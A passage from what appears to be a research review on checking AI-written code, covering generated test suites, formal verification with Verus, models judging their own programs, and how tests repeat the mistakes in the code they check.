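| The same, plus random inputs and inputs for each answer | 64.7% | 92.0% |
| The same, plus inputs aimed at flawed programs | 79.2% | 91.7% |

The last three rows use the same source of expected outputs, so the rise from 42.4% to 79.2% comes from the inputs. Part of the rise may come from having more inputs. On the hardest problems, the full set had a precision of only 55.9%, so nearly half of the programs it accepted were wrong.

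*rStar-Coder* also has a model write generators and validators, but it accepts an expected output when most candidate solutions agree on it. This requires no verified solution but brings back the risk that the candidates share a mistake.

### A pipeline from 12,275 problems to 2,723

In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline of this kind in unusual detail. They wanted to train models to write faster programs, so they first needed tests that could reject incorrect ones. They started with DeepMind's Code Contests, a collection of contest problems with human submissions labelled correct or incorrect.

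| Step | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Original collection | 12,275 |
| Remove overlaps with benchmarks and unclear descriptions | 11,468 |
| Keep problems with both correct and incorrect Python submissions | 6,706 |
| Rerun the submissions on the original tests to check their labels | 3,928 |
| Generate new tests, then filter tests, submissions and problems | 3,061 |
| Keep problems that still have new tests for both correctness and speed | 2,723 |

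For each problem, the model received the description and one correct human submission, and it wrote ten input generators but no expected outputs. Each generator ran 15 times, producing a mixture of edge cases, small inputs and inputs like the examples in the task. The computer ran up to ten correct human submissions on these inputs and accepted the set only if the outputs of at least two submissions matched on all 15. This produced 430,215 new correctness tests. A separate round with large inputs produced speed tests.

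The researchers checked the new correctness tests on 257 problems from a random sample. On average, 8.27% of the incorrect submissions to a problem passed the original tests, and 2.11% still passed after the new tests were added. On one problem, 26 incorrect submissions had passed the original tests, but all of them failed the new ones.

The evidence that better tests lead to better models is weaker. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own. On 105 LiveCodeBench problems, the model solved 38.5% at the first attempt before training, 37.0% after training with TACO's tests and 39.4% after training with their own. Those changes from the starting score amount to one or two problems. The share solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 56.2% to 57.1% with TACO's tests and, more clearly, to 64.8% with their own.

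Chambon and colleagues found no such benefit on LiveCodeBench. Their 32B model solved 56.4% of problems on the first attempt after training with the original tests and 55.3% after training with the extra correctness tests, a difference that may be due to chance.

### Writing tests for candidates that still look alike

A test generator based on one correct solution may miss the mistakes that candidate programs make. *EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore bases new tests on the candidates. GPT-4.1-mini first rewrites existing problems into harder ones, with about 20 tests each. Eight open models then each write eight programs per problem, for a total of 64 candidates.

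In each of three rounds, the test-writing model receives programs, existing tests and an execution matrix, and writes two sets of tests. For one set, it receives the two candidates that pass the most tests and three that differ greatly from one another, and it tries to find inputs that make the best ones fail. For the other, it receives five candidates with the same or nearly the same passes and failures. At least one of these five must pass each new test, and at least one must fail it.

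The model that writes the tests also supplies their expected outputs. The original problems have reference programs, but these may not solve the rewritten problems, and the pipeline doesn't run them to get the expected outputs. Instead, it removes tests that fewer than 10% of the 64 candidates pass, assuming that such tests are probably wrong.

This filter can also remove correct tests. Suppose that 59 of 64 candidates wrongly count the values below n and the other five are correct. Only those five, or 8%, pass a correct test that expects 3 for the list 3, 5, 5, 8, so the filter removes it. The other 92% pass an incorrect test that expects 1, so the filter keeps it. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee correct tests.

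Over the three rounds, the average number of tests per problem rose from 10.8 to 35.0, and the share of candidates that passed all of them fell from 43.8% to 31.2%. Either stricter tests or wrong tests would cause this fall. Training on the result gives better evidence. It raised Qwen3-4B's average score on standard coding benchmarks from 44.8 to 49.0. Training on the tests from before the three rounds raised it to 46.6, so the rounds added 2.4 points. Some of that gain may come from the collection's larger size, because it also grew from 18,803 to 21,642 problems.

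This supports writing tests for the candidates at hand. But Ruan and colleagues didn't compare a model's own expected outputs with those from a verified solution, so it doesn't show that the model's are as good.

### Checking code by proof

Even excellent tests cover only some inputs. A formal specification instead describes in mathematical terms which inputs are allowed and what the program must do with them. For a program that returns the largest value m in a list a, the specification can require that the list is not empty and that

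$$a_i \le m \text{ for every } i, \qquad a_i = m \text{ for some } i$$

A formal verifier is a program that tries to prove that code meets such a specification on every allowed input. Verus, a verifier for Rust code, is sound, meaning that any program it accepts meets the specification, provided Verus itself works correctly. It isn't complete, so it may reject correct code. Programmers help it by adding statements to the code, such as that m is the largest value so far each time a loop repeats.

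Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, built a training loop around Verus:

1. The model makes ten attempts to write a program and its proof for each specification.
2. Verus checks every attempt.
3. Fine-tuning starts again from the original model, using one accepted program for each specification that has any.
4. The share of accepted attempts shows how hard each specification is. The model sees examples labelled by difficulty and writes new specifications from easy to very hard.
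5. The new specifications join the old ones, and the loop repeats.

The researchers fine-tuned only on accepted programs because a method that also penalises rejected ones would punish correct code that Verus failed to prove.

They used Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model, and compared the loop with the same training on the given specifications alone. In both cases, the model trained on each benchmark's specifications without any human solutions. The table shows how often a single attempt passed Verus.

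| Benchmark, in a version for Verus | Given specifications only | With invented specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus (274 problems) | 34.5% | 65.6% |
| MBPP (78 problems) | 3.8% | 36.8% |
| HumanEval (85 functions) | 5.6% | 19.1% |

The model also improved on problems outside its training. When it started from the Dafny2Verus specifications, inventing new ones raised its score from 11.0% to 25.3% on MBPP and from 11.0% to 16.2% on HumanEval. Inventing 1,000 specifications in one round brought the Dafny2Verus score to 21.0%, while inventing them in five rounds of 200 brought it to 42.3%.

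The loop's invented tasks were useful only because Verus, which is outside the model, checked the solutions. When Wilf and colleagues trained on every attempt, whether or not it passed, the Dafny2Verus score fell from 65.6% to 31.8%, slightly worse than training on verified programs without inventing any specifications.

### What an outside check cannot supply

Verified solutions are easiest to find for problems that people have already solved many times. Even among the contest problems that He and colleagues collected, only 68% had a verified solution. Someone who asks a model for a new program rarely has a correct version to compare it with. The exceptions are tasks such as translating an old program into another language or making it faster, where the old program can supply the expected outputs. For most other work, verified solutions are more useful for training a model than for checking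 its answer to a new request.

A solution labelled correct may also be wrong. He et al. report that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a widely used collection of problems, are wrong. Requiring several human solutions to agree reduces the risk but does not remove it. Sion and April cite a classic experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programs that people wrote independently still tended to fail on the same inputs.

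Chambon and colleagues ran into this difficulty. Before filtering, their new tests cut the average pass rate of supposedly correct submissions from 99.99% to 89.98%. On one problem, the new tests found real bugs in 7% of these submissions. On another, the inputs were so large that most correct programs ran out of time. On a third, an input broke the rules of the task. Some problems also have several right answers, so an exact comparison rejects correct programs. In a study by He and colleagues, 25.4% of the problems needed a special comparison program, and a model wrote those programs too.

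Chambon and colleagues handled the uncertainty with cut-offs. They removed a correctness test if more than 20% of the supposedly correct submissions timed out on it, or if more than 40% crashed or gave a different answer, though they limited how many tests each problem could lose this way. They dropped a problem if it lost more than a quarter of its correct submissions or if more than 5% of its incorrect ones still passed. These rules make the data cleaner, but they may remove some of the problems where good edge cases matter most.

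A formal proof shows that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what the user wanted. If a model misreads "at most n" and specifies a count of the values below n, Verus can prove that a wrong program meets that specification for every possible list. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that a specification can also be too weak. For example, if a specification for finding a list's maximum requires only a result at least as large as every value in the list, a program could ignore the list and always return the largest integer the computer can store.

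This matters less in Wilf and colleagues' training loop, where the model invents the specifications and any well-formed one can serve as an exercise, but it matters a great deal when the specification has to express a user's request. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), which used 500 real software issues, an agent that had to write its own specification did no better than one working without any, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that a model that sees faulty code while writing a specification may describe the fault as intended behaviour.

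Sion and April conclude that a person has to approve what the software must do, because no test or proof can settle that. Independent testers can help by showing where a specification is unclear. Sion and April left five points open in one specification, including whether an empty payment key is valid. A fresh copy of the model raised that question in all five runs when it wrote tests both before and after reading the code, while the model that had written the service never raised it.

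## Can a model tell its own correct code from its own wrong code?

Trusted tests, verified solutions and human approval all take time or money. A model that could identify its own wrong programs would reduce the need for them, which is why much of the argument about self-improvement depends on how well models can do this.

In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have a model answer the same question several times. They score one answer picked at random, then show the model all of its answers and score the one it chooses as best. Because both scores come from the same set of answers, the difference between them measures only the model's skill at choosing.

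The test covered 14 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4-turbo, with questions on school mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions. In 54 of 56 experiments, having a model choose among its own answers brought no statistically reliable gain over picking one at random. None of the tasks involved writing code, and the models are now old. Some models also had little room to improve. On the mathematics problems, a random answer from GPT-4-turbo was right 93.6% of the time, and its chosen answer 94.3%.

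In a follow-up experiment, the researchers multiplied or divided the wrong mathematics answers by 100 to make them easier to spot, and every model they tried then chose better. How well a model judges its answers therefore depends on how plausible its mistakes are. This matters for current coding models, whose mistakes are often very plausible.

### Twenty requests in a row

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten current models as coding agents. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 consecutive code changes, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. For each change, a language model wrote a specification based on the developers' tests, which stayed hidden from the agents. An agent receives the specifications one at a time, each in a fresh conversation, and builds on the code left by its earlier work. It can write and run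 its own tests, and it submits when it judges the request done, without being told whether its code was correct.

A chain is complete if the final code passes all the hidden tests. On average, the agents completed 51% of chains. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 66.7%, GPT-6 Astra reached 53.2%, and Claude Opus 4.8 came last with 39.2%.

The paper compares the 51% with a 95% success rate on requests taken one at a time. This exaggerates the decline, because a chain needs 20 successes. If each request succeeded independently 95% of the time, only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of chains would have all 20 succeed. The agents did better than this partly because a chain still counts as a success if a later request repairs an earlier mistake. In just under 40% of attempts, every request was right the first time and nothing broke along the way.

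Agents built on their own code almost as successfully as on the developers' code, as long as their own code was correct. When all the earlier requests had passed their hidden tests, the success rates on the next request differed by an average of one percentage point. Cuadron and Gupta gave three models the same requests on the developers' code and on code with an undetected mistake. The models failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on the faulty code, although the smallest of these differences could be due to chance.

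The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but a passing run was almost no evidence that the work was correct. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3% still failed their hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. Since 59% of the failures came after a passing run, about 9% of the submissions without one must have failed.

Tests based on existing code may repeat its mistakes, so Cuadron and Gupta also had four models write test suites from the specification alone. They ran each suite on the developers' correct code and, when available, on wrong code for the same request.

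| Model | Suites that pass the correct code | Suites that fail the wrong code | Projects with wrong code to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |

Most of these suites would reject correct code, partly because one wrong test makes a whole suite fail. If a suite has 20 tests and each is right 95% of the time, only about 36% of such suites contain no wrong test. Some suites also didn't run at all. A rule that counts passes, like those in CodeT and CoSPlay, can tolerate a few wrong tests, so the same suites might still help choose among candidates. The results on wrong code come from too few projects to rank the models.

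### Pairs of right and wrong programs

A second agent might notice what the one that wrote the code missed. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten models and paired each with a correct implementation that the same model had written for the same request in another attempt. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 programs, one at a time.

Each reviewer worked in a fresh copy of the project, with nothing to identify who wrote the code. It could read the code and write and run tests, within a limit of 60 model calls and 45 minutes of running time, but it could not see the hidden tests. Every wrong program was paired with a correct one for the same request, so a reviewer couldn't score well just by recognising which requests were hard. The weakness in Zhang and colleagues' evidence for self-judgement was that it didn't rule this out.

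The study measures reviewers by Youden's J, which combines the same two numbers as balanced accuracy, the share of correct programs accepted (a) and the share of wrong programs rejected (r):

$$J = a + r - 1$$

J is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for a reviewer whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Suppose there are 100 correct programs and 100 wrong ones. A lenient reviewer that accepts 95 of each has a = 0.95 and r = 0.05, and a strict reviewer that accepts 40 of each has a = 0.40 and r = 0.60, so J = 0 for both. A reviewer that accepts 90 correct programs and 30 wrong ones has J = 0.90 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.60. Its balanced accuracy, (1 + J)/2, is 80%.

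| Reviewer | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | J | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 | 9.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 | 12.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 | 4.8% |
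| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 | 8.6% |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 | 8.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 | 3.7% |

The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Seven were lenient and accepted at least 77% of the wrong programs. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Some reviews ended without a verdict, which lowers J and explains why the two GLM models score worse than you would expect from their first two columns.

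Reviewers usually gave both programs in a pair the same verdict. The table implies that GPT-6 Astra judged 8.6% of pairs correctly, reversed the verdicts on about 7.4%, and gave both programs the same verdict in the other 84%. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 18.8% correctly and reversed about 3.6%, so its verdicts do contain some information about the code.

Reviewers were no better at judging their own code than other models' code. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong programs, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong programs. They also rejected fewer of their own correct programs, 14% to 34% compared with 45% to 61%. They were more lenient with their own code by about the same amount whether it was wrong or correct. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong programs and 75% of other models' wrong programs. The reviewers didn't know who had written the code, so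 the most likely reason for the leniency is that a model tends to interpret a request the same way when it reviews code as when it writes it.

Some of the wrong programs may have been impossible to detect. Cuadron and Gupta used language models to label the causes of 4,787 failures in the chains, and 795 (17%) were labelled as caused by hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or contradicted it. No human checked these labels. If 17% of the wrong programs in the review were also of this kind and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted all of them, it would have rejected 28% of the other wrong programs, compared with 23% of all wrong programs. Its J would rise from 0.15 to about 0.20, which is still poor.

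Other programs met the current request but broke something added for an earlier one. In one project, request 8 was for three decorators, which are markers placed above a function to change what it does. Two of them had to work both alone and with the others. Request 9 was for all three to work together on one function. Because the decorators were new, GPT-5.6 treated them as having no earlier behaviour to preserve, and rewrote those two so that they no longer worked alone. A reviewer who knew only about request 9 could easily approve this change.

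### Why strong coding and weak checking can go together

Models complete 95% of single requests but can barely tell whether a request has been met. These results cover different sets of programs. The 95% covers all requests, while half the programs in the review contain a mistake that their author missed. Agents test and repair their code before they submit it, which removes the easy mistakes and leaves the ones that are harder to find.

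Suppose an agent's first drafts contain 100 mistakes, of which 80 are slips and 20 are misreadings of the request. Its checks catch 95% of the slips and 10% of the misreadings, which leaves 4 slips and 18 misreadings in the code it submits. A second check with the same catch rates would find only about 25% of these remaining mistakes, compared with the 78% found by the first.

The review experiment measures only how much another review adds to finished work. Self-judgement may be much more useful for finding mistakes in rough drafts, which the experiment doesn't measure.

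A reviewer model from another company may not help much either, because different models often fail at the same points. When two models both failed in a chain of requests, their first failures came at the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with the 5.4% expected if their failures were unrelated.

Mistakes also seem to get harder to find as models improve. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models find errors in the steps of mathematical solutions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, more easily than errors by the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching its own errors. A checker may therefore have to improve to keep finding the same share of mistakes.

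Training may be another reason for the imbalance. The usual reinforcement learning for code rewards a model for writing a program that passes, but not for recognising one that fails. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to check its answers improved the answers about as much as ordinary training did. This suggests that models check poorly partly because of how developers have trained them, and that developers could improve checking without giving up gains elsewhere.

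A model that does poorly at reviewing single programs may still be good at choosing between programs. The comparator that helped Sunkaraneni and colleagues choose well on SWE-bench Verified is given two programs together, so it can find where they differ and compare each behaviour with the request. A BOBA-Bench reviewer is given one program and has to look for a mistake that may not be there. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) also proposes comparing a model's answers in pairs. Cuadron and Gupta didn't show reviewers both programs in a pair at once, so we don't know how much doing so would have helped.

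### One message from outside

If agents fail because they don't notice their mistakes, telling them that a mistake exists should help. Cuadron and Gupta reran the chains to test this. This time, whenever a hidden test failed after any of the first 19 requests, they sent the agent the specification again and told it that outside verification had failed and that it should repair the code. They didn't identify the mistake, and they gave the agent one chance to fix it.

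Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gains ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and the three GPT models' gains were small enough to be due to chance. The extra repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which working code broke at some point, probably because the agent began each repair in a fresh conversation with no memory of writing the code.

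Even when an agent knows that its code is wrong, it often can't find out why. In a separate experiment, five agents received the message in the same conversation in which they had made the mistake, and they repaired 29% to 45% of their mistakes in one attempt. Naming the failing tests raised the repair rate from about 30% to about 47% for both GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3. Without the names, the two models needed three or four rounds of the same message to reach about 47%, and more than 40% of the mistakes remained after eight rounds.

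The message was always right because it came from the hidden tests. A person trying out the software would sometimes be wrong, so Cuadron and Gupta also rejected some correct submissions at random. In continuous conversations with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered chain completion by at most 2 points. Rejecting half of the correct submissions cancelled most of the benefit.

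These results allow a rough estimate of how useful a model would be as the source of the message. Agents made a new mistake in about 86 of every 1,000 requests. If the rates from the review experiment held, Claude Opus 5.5 would catch 20 of these 86 mistakes and wrongly reject 71 of the 914 good submissions. So few false alarms would do little harm, but 66 mistakes would remain. GPT-6 Astra would catch 51 mistakes but wrongly reject 534 good submissions, which would probably cancel most of the benefit.

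### Choosing among eight answers in mathematics

The wrong programs in BOBA-Bench had already passed their authors' checks. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, a 2026 workshop paper, Jain instead studied how well models choose among fresh samples. The problems were 86 questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Every AIME answer is a whole number, so grading is exact and avoids the doubts about hidden tests for code.

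GPT-5.4-mini answered each of 86 problems eight times. At least one answer was correct on 54.7% of the problems, and the model chose a correct answer on 41.9%. Jain calculates that it recovered 36% of the possible gain over a single answer, which implies that a single answer was correct about 35% of the time. The model's judgement therefore added about 7 percentage points, but on 11 problems it chose a wrong answer when it had a correct one. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its possible gain. Majority voting did not fix this, because the answers varied too much.

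A stronger judge from another model family raised the share of correct choices by 3.5 percentage points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. On 86 problems, these changes amount to three problems and two problems respectively, so either could be due to chance. The stronger of the two models also had the larger gap between producing a right answer and choosing it. Jain argues from this that the gap widens as models improve, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

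Even a capable outside judge can make many mistakes. In *SIEVE*, Kim had Gemini 3 Flash Preview check answers from six small models on school mathematics and HumanEval. In the worst case, Gemini accepted 89.5% of the wrong answers from one of Google's Gemma models. When the small models checked their own work, none improved on the mathematics problems, and Gemma's apparent gains on HumanEval could be due to chance.

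These results on mathematics may not carry over to code, because a program can be run. If a task has only one correct output for each input and two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them is wrong. A model choosing between two numbers can't run them and can only go over the reasoning again.

### Training a model to predict what its code prints

Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models to check code by working out what it would do. Their method, in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, has three steps:

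1. The researchers run about 30 million Python functions and record how the variables change from line to line. Another model turns each record into an explanation in ordinary language, and the researchers discard explanations that end in the wrong output. The model they are training learns from the rest.
2. In reinforcement learning, the model sees a program and an input and predicts the output. A correct prediction earns +1 and a wrong one −1.
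3. To choose among its own programs, the model predicts what each would print for the example tests in the task description. It submits the program that it expects to pass the most tests.

CWM, an open model for code, correctly predicted the output of its own programs 57.7% of the time on one set of contest problems. A version trained both to solve problems and to predict outputs reached 80.2%. Choosing programs by these predictions raised the share of problems solved by 2 to 8 percentage points compared with submitting a single program. Choosing them by actually running the example tests did only slightly better.

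The researchers also had models repair their programs using the predicted outputs as feedback. Without the training, this lowered the share of problems Qwen3-32B solved by 10.6 percentage points on one benchmark and 20.1 on the other, because the model predicted outputs poorly and didn't use the feedback. After training, CWM repaired a failing program in 10.4% of attempts on one benchmark and broke a working one in 5.0%, which raised the share solved from 57.8% to 63.2%.

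These gains depend on tests that can be trusted because the people who set the problems wrote the expected outputs. A model that has misread "at most n" can find its mistake if the task description includes an example with n in the list. Without such an example, it has to work out the expected output itself and is likely to repeat the misreading.

Models often write code that fails even the example tests given in the task description. On the same benchmark, a single program from Qwen3-32B passed all the example tests 56.3% of the time, while at least one of ten programs passed them all on 79.0% of the problems. Using the example tests to choose among several programs can therefore help a good deal.

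Simulation is most useful when running a program is slow, expensive or impossible. Maimon and colleagues have so far shown that it works for single-file contest programs, but it is still weak on hard calculations such as multiplying large numbers. It would probably not have helped the BOBA-Bench reviewers much, because they could already run the code. They had trouble working out which cases to try and what the program should do in them.

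## Do a model's tests repeat the mistakes in its code?

Like the BOBA-Bench reviewers, a model that writes tests has to work out what the program should do, because every test needs an expected output. The tests are less useful the more often they repeat the program's mistakes.

### Independent and shared errors

Suppose a model misreads 20% of tasks when it writes the code and 20% when it writes the tests. If the two misreadings are independent, both happen on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of tasks. If a single misreading causes both, they happen together on 20%. For a correlation ρ between these extremes, the probability is

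$$P(\text{both wrong}) = 0.04 + 0.16\rho$$

so a correlation of 0.5 gives 12%. Over 100 tasks, the two extremes look like this:

| Outcome | Independent misreadings | One misreading causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Code and tests both right | 64 | 80 |
| Only the code wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Only the tests wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Code and tests both wrong | 4 | 20 |

If the misreadings behind the code and the tests are independent and the test inputs are good, the code and tests conflict on 32 tasks. The code is wrong in 16 of these and the tests are wrong in the other 16, so someone has to check which is at fault, but the conflicts expose 16 of the 20 wrong programs. If the same misreading causes the errors in both, the code and tests never conflict and all 20 wrong programs pass.

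Separate authors don't guarantee independent errors. Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the outputs. This method, N-version programming, dates from 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), and the low cost of model-written code has revived interest in it. If three versions each fail on 1% of inputs independently, at least two fail on the same input about 0.03% of the time. But if half of each version's failures fall on inputs that defeat all three, the vote fails on at least 0.5% of inputs, about 17 times as often.

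*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions from one specification. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that each version was extremely reliable, but that several failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. Supporters of multiversion programming objected, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Extra versions can still help, though a University of Washington lecture slide describes the benefit as additive rather than multiplicative.

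Those programmers worked separately, so the failures they shared probably came from difficulties in the task or from habits common among programmers. When a model tests its own code, another possible cause is that the same model writes the code and the tests, and its wrong programs tend to resemble one another. The model may also have the faulty code in its context when it writes the tests.

### Tests written with the faulty code in view

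Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how seeing the code affects the tests a model writes, in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They used five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, and three benchmarks (HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench). Each model wrote ten programs per task. From the programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, the researchers dropped any that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests and chose the one that failed the fewest. The faults in the study were therefore harder to find than average.

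The models then wrote tests in one of four settings:

- a new conversation with only the task description;
- a new conversation with the description and the faulty program;
- a new conversation with only the faulty program;
- the conversation in which the model had supposedly just written the faulty program. The researchers inserted the stored program as the model's reply, so that every setting used the same fault.

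A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, while those written later in the coding conversation detected about 14%. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 18 for GPT-4.1-mini and was statistically reliable for all five models.

Showing the program in a new conversation did similar harm, lowering detection by 13 points on average. Removing the task description while still showing the program lowered detection by only another 2 points, which could be due to chance. The models seem to have inferred what the program should do mainly from the program itself.

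Asking the models to summarise the code first, reason step by step, or question and correct their first set of tests didn't solve the problem. When the models could see the faulty program, each method's fault detection rate was still, on average, 13 to 16 points lower than that of plain tests written from the description.

Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, did not explain the difference either. It was above 94% in nearly every setting, whatever the detection rate. A test can run every line and still miss a mistake. For example, the program that counts values below n has a one-line body, so a test with the list [3, 8] and n = 5 covers all of it without revealing the mistake. The number of tests also failed to explain the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it questioned its own work and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set found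 more faults.

Tests written with the code in view probably detected fewer faults because many of them paired a useful input with a wrong expected output. An input can make the faulty program and the reference solution behave differently even when the test expects the wrong answer. Tests written from the description alone often triggered such a difference for the fewest faults, yet they detected the most. Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the expected outputs one by one, so they offer this only as a probable cause.

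Every program in the study was wrong, so we can't tell how often these tests would reject correct code. The study also doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that a correct program helps a model find edge cases. But a developer rarely knows in advance whether the code is correct, and asking for tests first, or in a new conversation, takes almost no extra effort. On MBPP, tests written from deliberately weakened descriptions still detected 11 to 14 points more faults than tests written with the code in view, so the advantage didn't depend on a precise description.

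Even the better tests missed three out of four faults. Some faults were hard to find, and others may have been missed because the model misread the task in the same way when it wrote the code and the tests. Separating these explanations would require comparing a model's own tests with tests from other models.

### Tests from the same model and from other models

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, made such a comparison for code that has to keep working after a software upgrade. Old code may still run on a new version of Python, Node.js or SQLite but give a different result. For example, a value that used to print as `Priority.HIGH` may now print as 3. Models had to repair the old code by choosing replacement pieces from a menu. A system released each repair that passed the visible checks, and hidden checks tested whether it was correct.

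Checks on ordinary inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs that the menu allowed. Adding one edge case, which the researchers wrote from the release notes, cut this to 6.5%.

Four models also wrote up to three test inputs each before attempting their repairs. The expected outputs came from running the old program on the old version of the software. The researchers then used each model's inputs to check every model's wrong repairs. The table gives the share of wrong repairs released on the 21 tasks for which all four models wrote a usable input.

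| Who wrote the tests | GPT-5.6-luna's repairs | Qwen3-8B's repairs | gpt-oss-20b's repairs | Qwen3.6-35B's repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0% | 15.7% | 12.5% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0% | 14.3% | 17.9% | 10.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.0% | 25.7% | 26.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 40.0% | 15.7% | 21.4% | 23.4% |

On average, a model's own tests let through 16.1% of its wrong repairs, and other models' tests let through 18.7%. GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model but the most capable of the four, wrote the best tests overall. Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the test writer's ability may matter more than its independence from the model that wrote the repair. They planned this comparison after seeing their results and treat the conclusion as a hypothesis.

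We should be cautious about the close averages, because they depend heavily on GPT-5.6-luna, whose tests caught all of its own wrong repairs. The other three models' own tests let through 21.5% of their wrong repairs, compared with 13.7% for tests from other models. Some of that gap exists because GPT-5.6-luna writes good tests, but excluding its tests still leaves 21.5% and 15.6%. The figures also vary by chance. In another run with the same instructions, GPT-5.6-luna's tests let through 2.9% of Qwen3-8B's wrong repairs instead of 15.7%.

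### Seeing the code and sharing a model

The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest, because they varied different things. Konstantinou and colleagues varied whether the test writer saw the faulty code. *Accepted but Wrong* compared different test writers, and the models wrote their tests before any repair existed, so faulty repairs could not influence the tests.

The expected outputs, the part of a test where a misreading does the most harm, also came from the old program rather than the model. A model could therefore repeat its mistake only by failing to choose an input that revealed it. This makes the close averages weak evidence about models that have to work out the expected outputs themselves.

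A later experiment in the same paper comes closer to that situation. Three of the models wrote whole programs and, in the same reply, up to five test cases with the outputs they expected. The table covers programs that ran without errors on the ordinary input.

| Model | Wrong programs | Of these, passed the ordinary input and the model's own tests | Correct programs | Of these, failed the model's own tests |
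|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 9 (21%) | 94 | 61 (65%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 65 | 10 (15%) | 109 | 53 (49%) |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23 | 15 (65%) | 176 | 23 (13%) |

The two weaker models' tests caught most of their wrong programs, but they also rejected about half or more of the correct ones. GPT-5.6-luna wrote far fewer wrong programs, and its tests let most of them through. Programs that passed its tests were still the most likely to be correct, at 91%, compared with 79% for gpt-oss-20b and 85% for Qwen3.6-35B. A more capable model seems to make fewer mistakes but to repeat a larger share of them in its tests. That would fit the idea that slips disappear before misreadings do, although 23 wrong programs are too few to establish it.

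This experiment can't separate the two causes either, because the model wrote the code and the tests in one reply. A better experiment would take a set of faulty programs and have both the model that wrote them and other models write tests for them, with and without seeing the code. Each model would supply its own expected outputs. Using a different model to write the tests is unlikely to remove the problem completely. Chen, Zhu and colleagues cite a July 2026 study in which programs from twelve different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

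### What wrong tests do to repairs

If a test shares the program's mistake, the program passes and nobody repairs it. If the test is wrong in a way the program isn't, the program fails and the model tries to repair it, even though it may be correct. In the example with independent misreadings, 32 programs fail their tests, and changing them all to pass would fix 16 and damage the other 16.

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, observed this damage in four models from 2024. Each model wrote a program and ten tests from the task description. If the program failed a test, the model saw the input, expected output and actual output, and could revise the program. It had up to two rounds of revision. The researchers repeated the experiment with trusted tests. The table gives the share of HumanEval+ problems solved.

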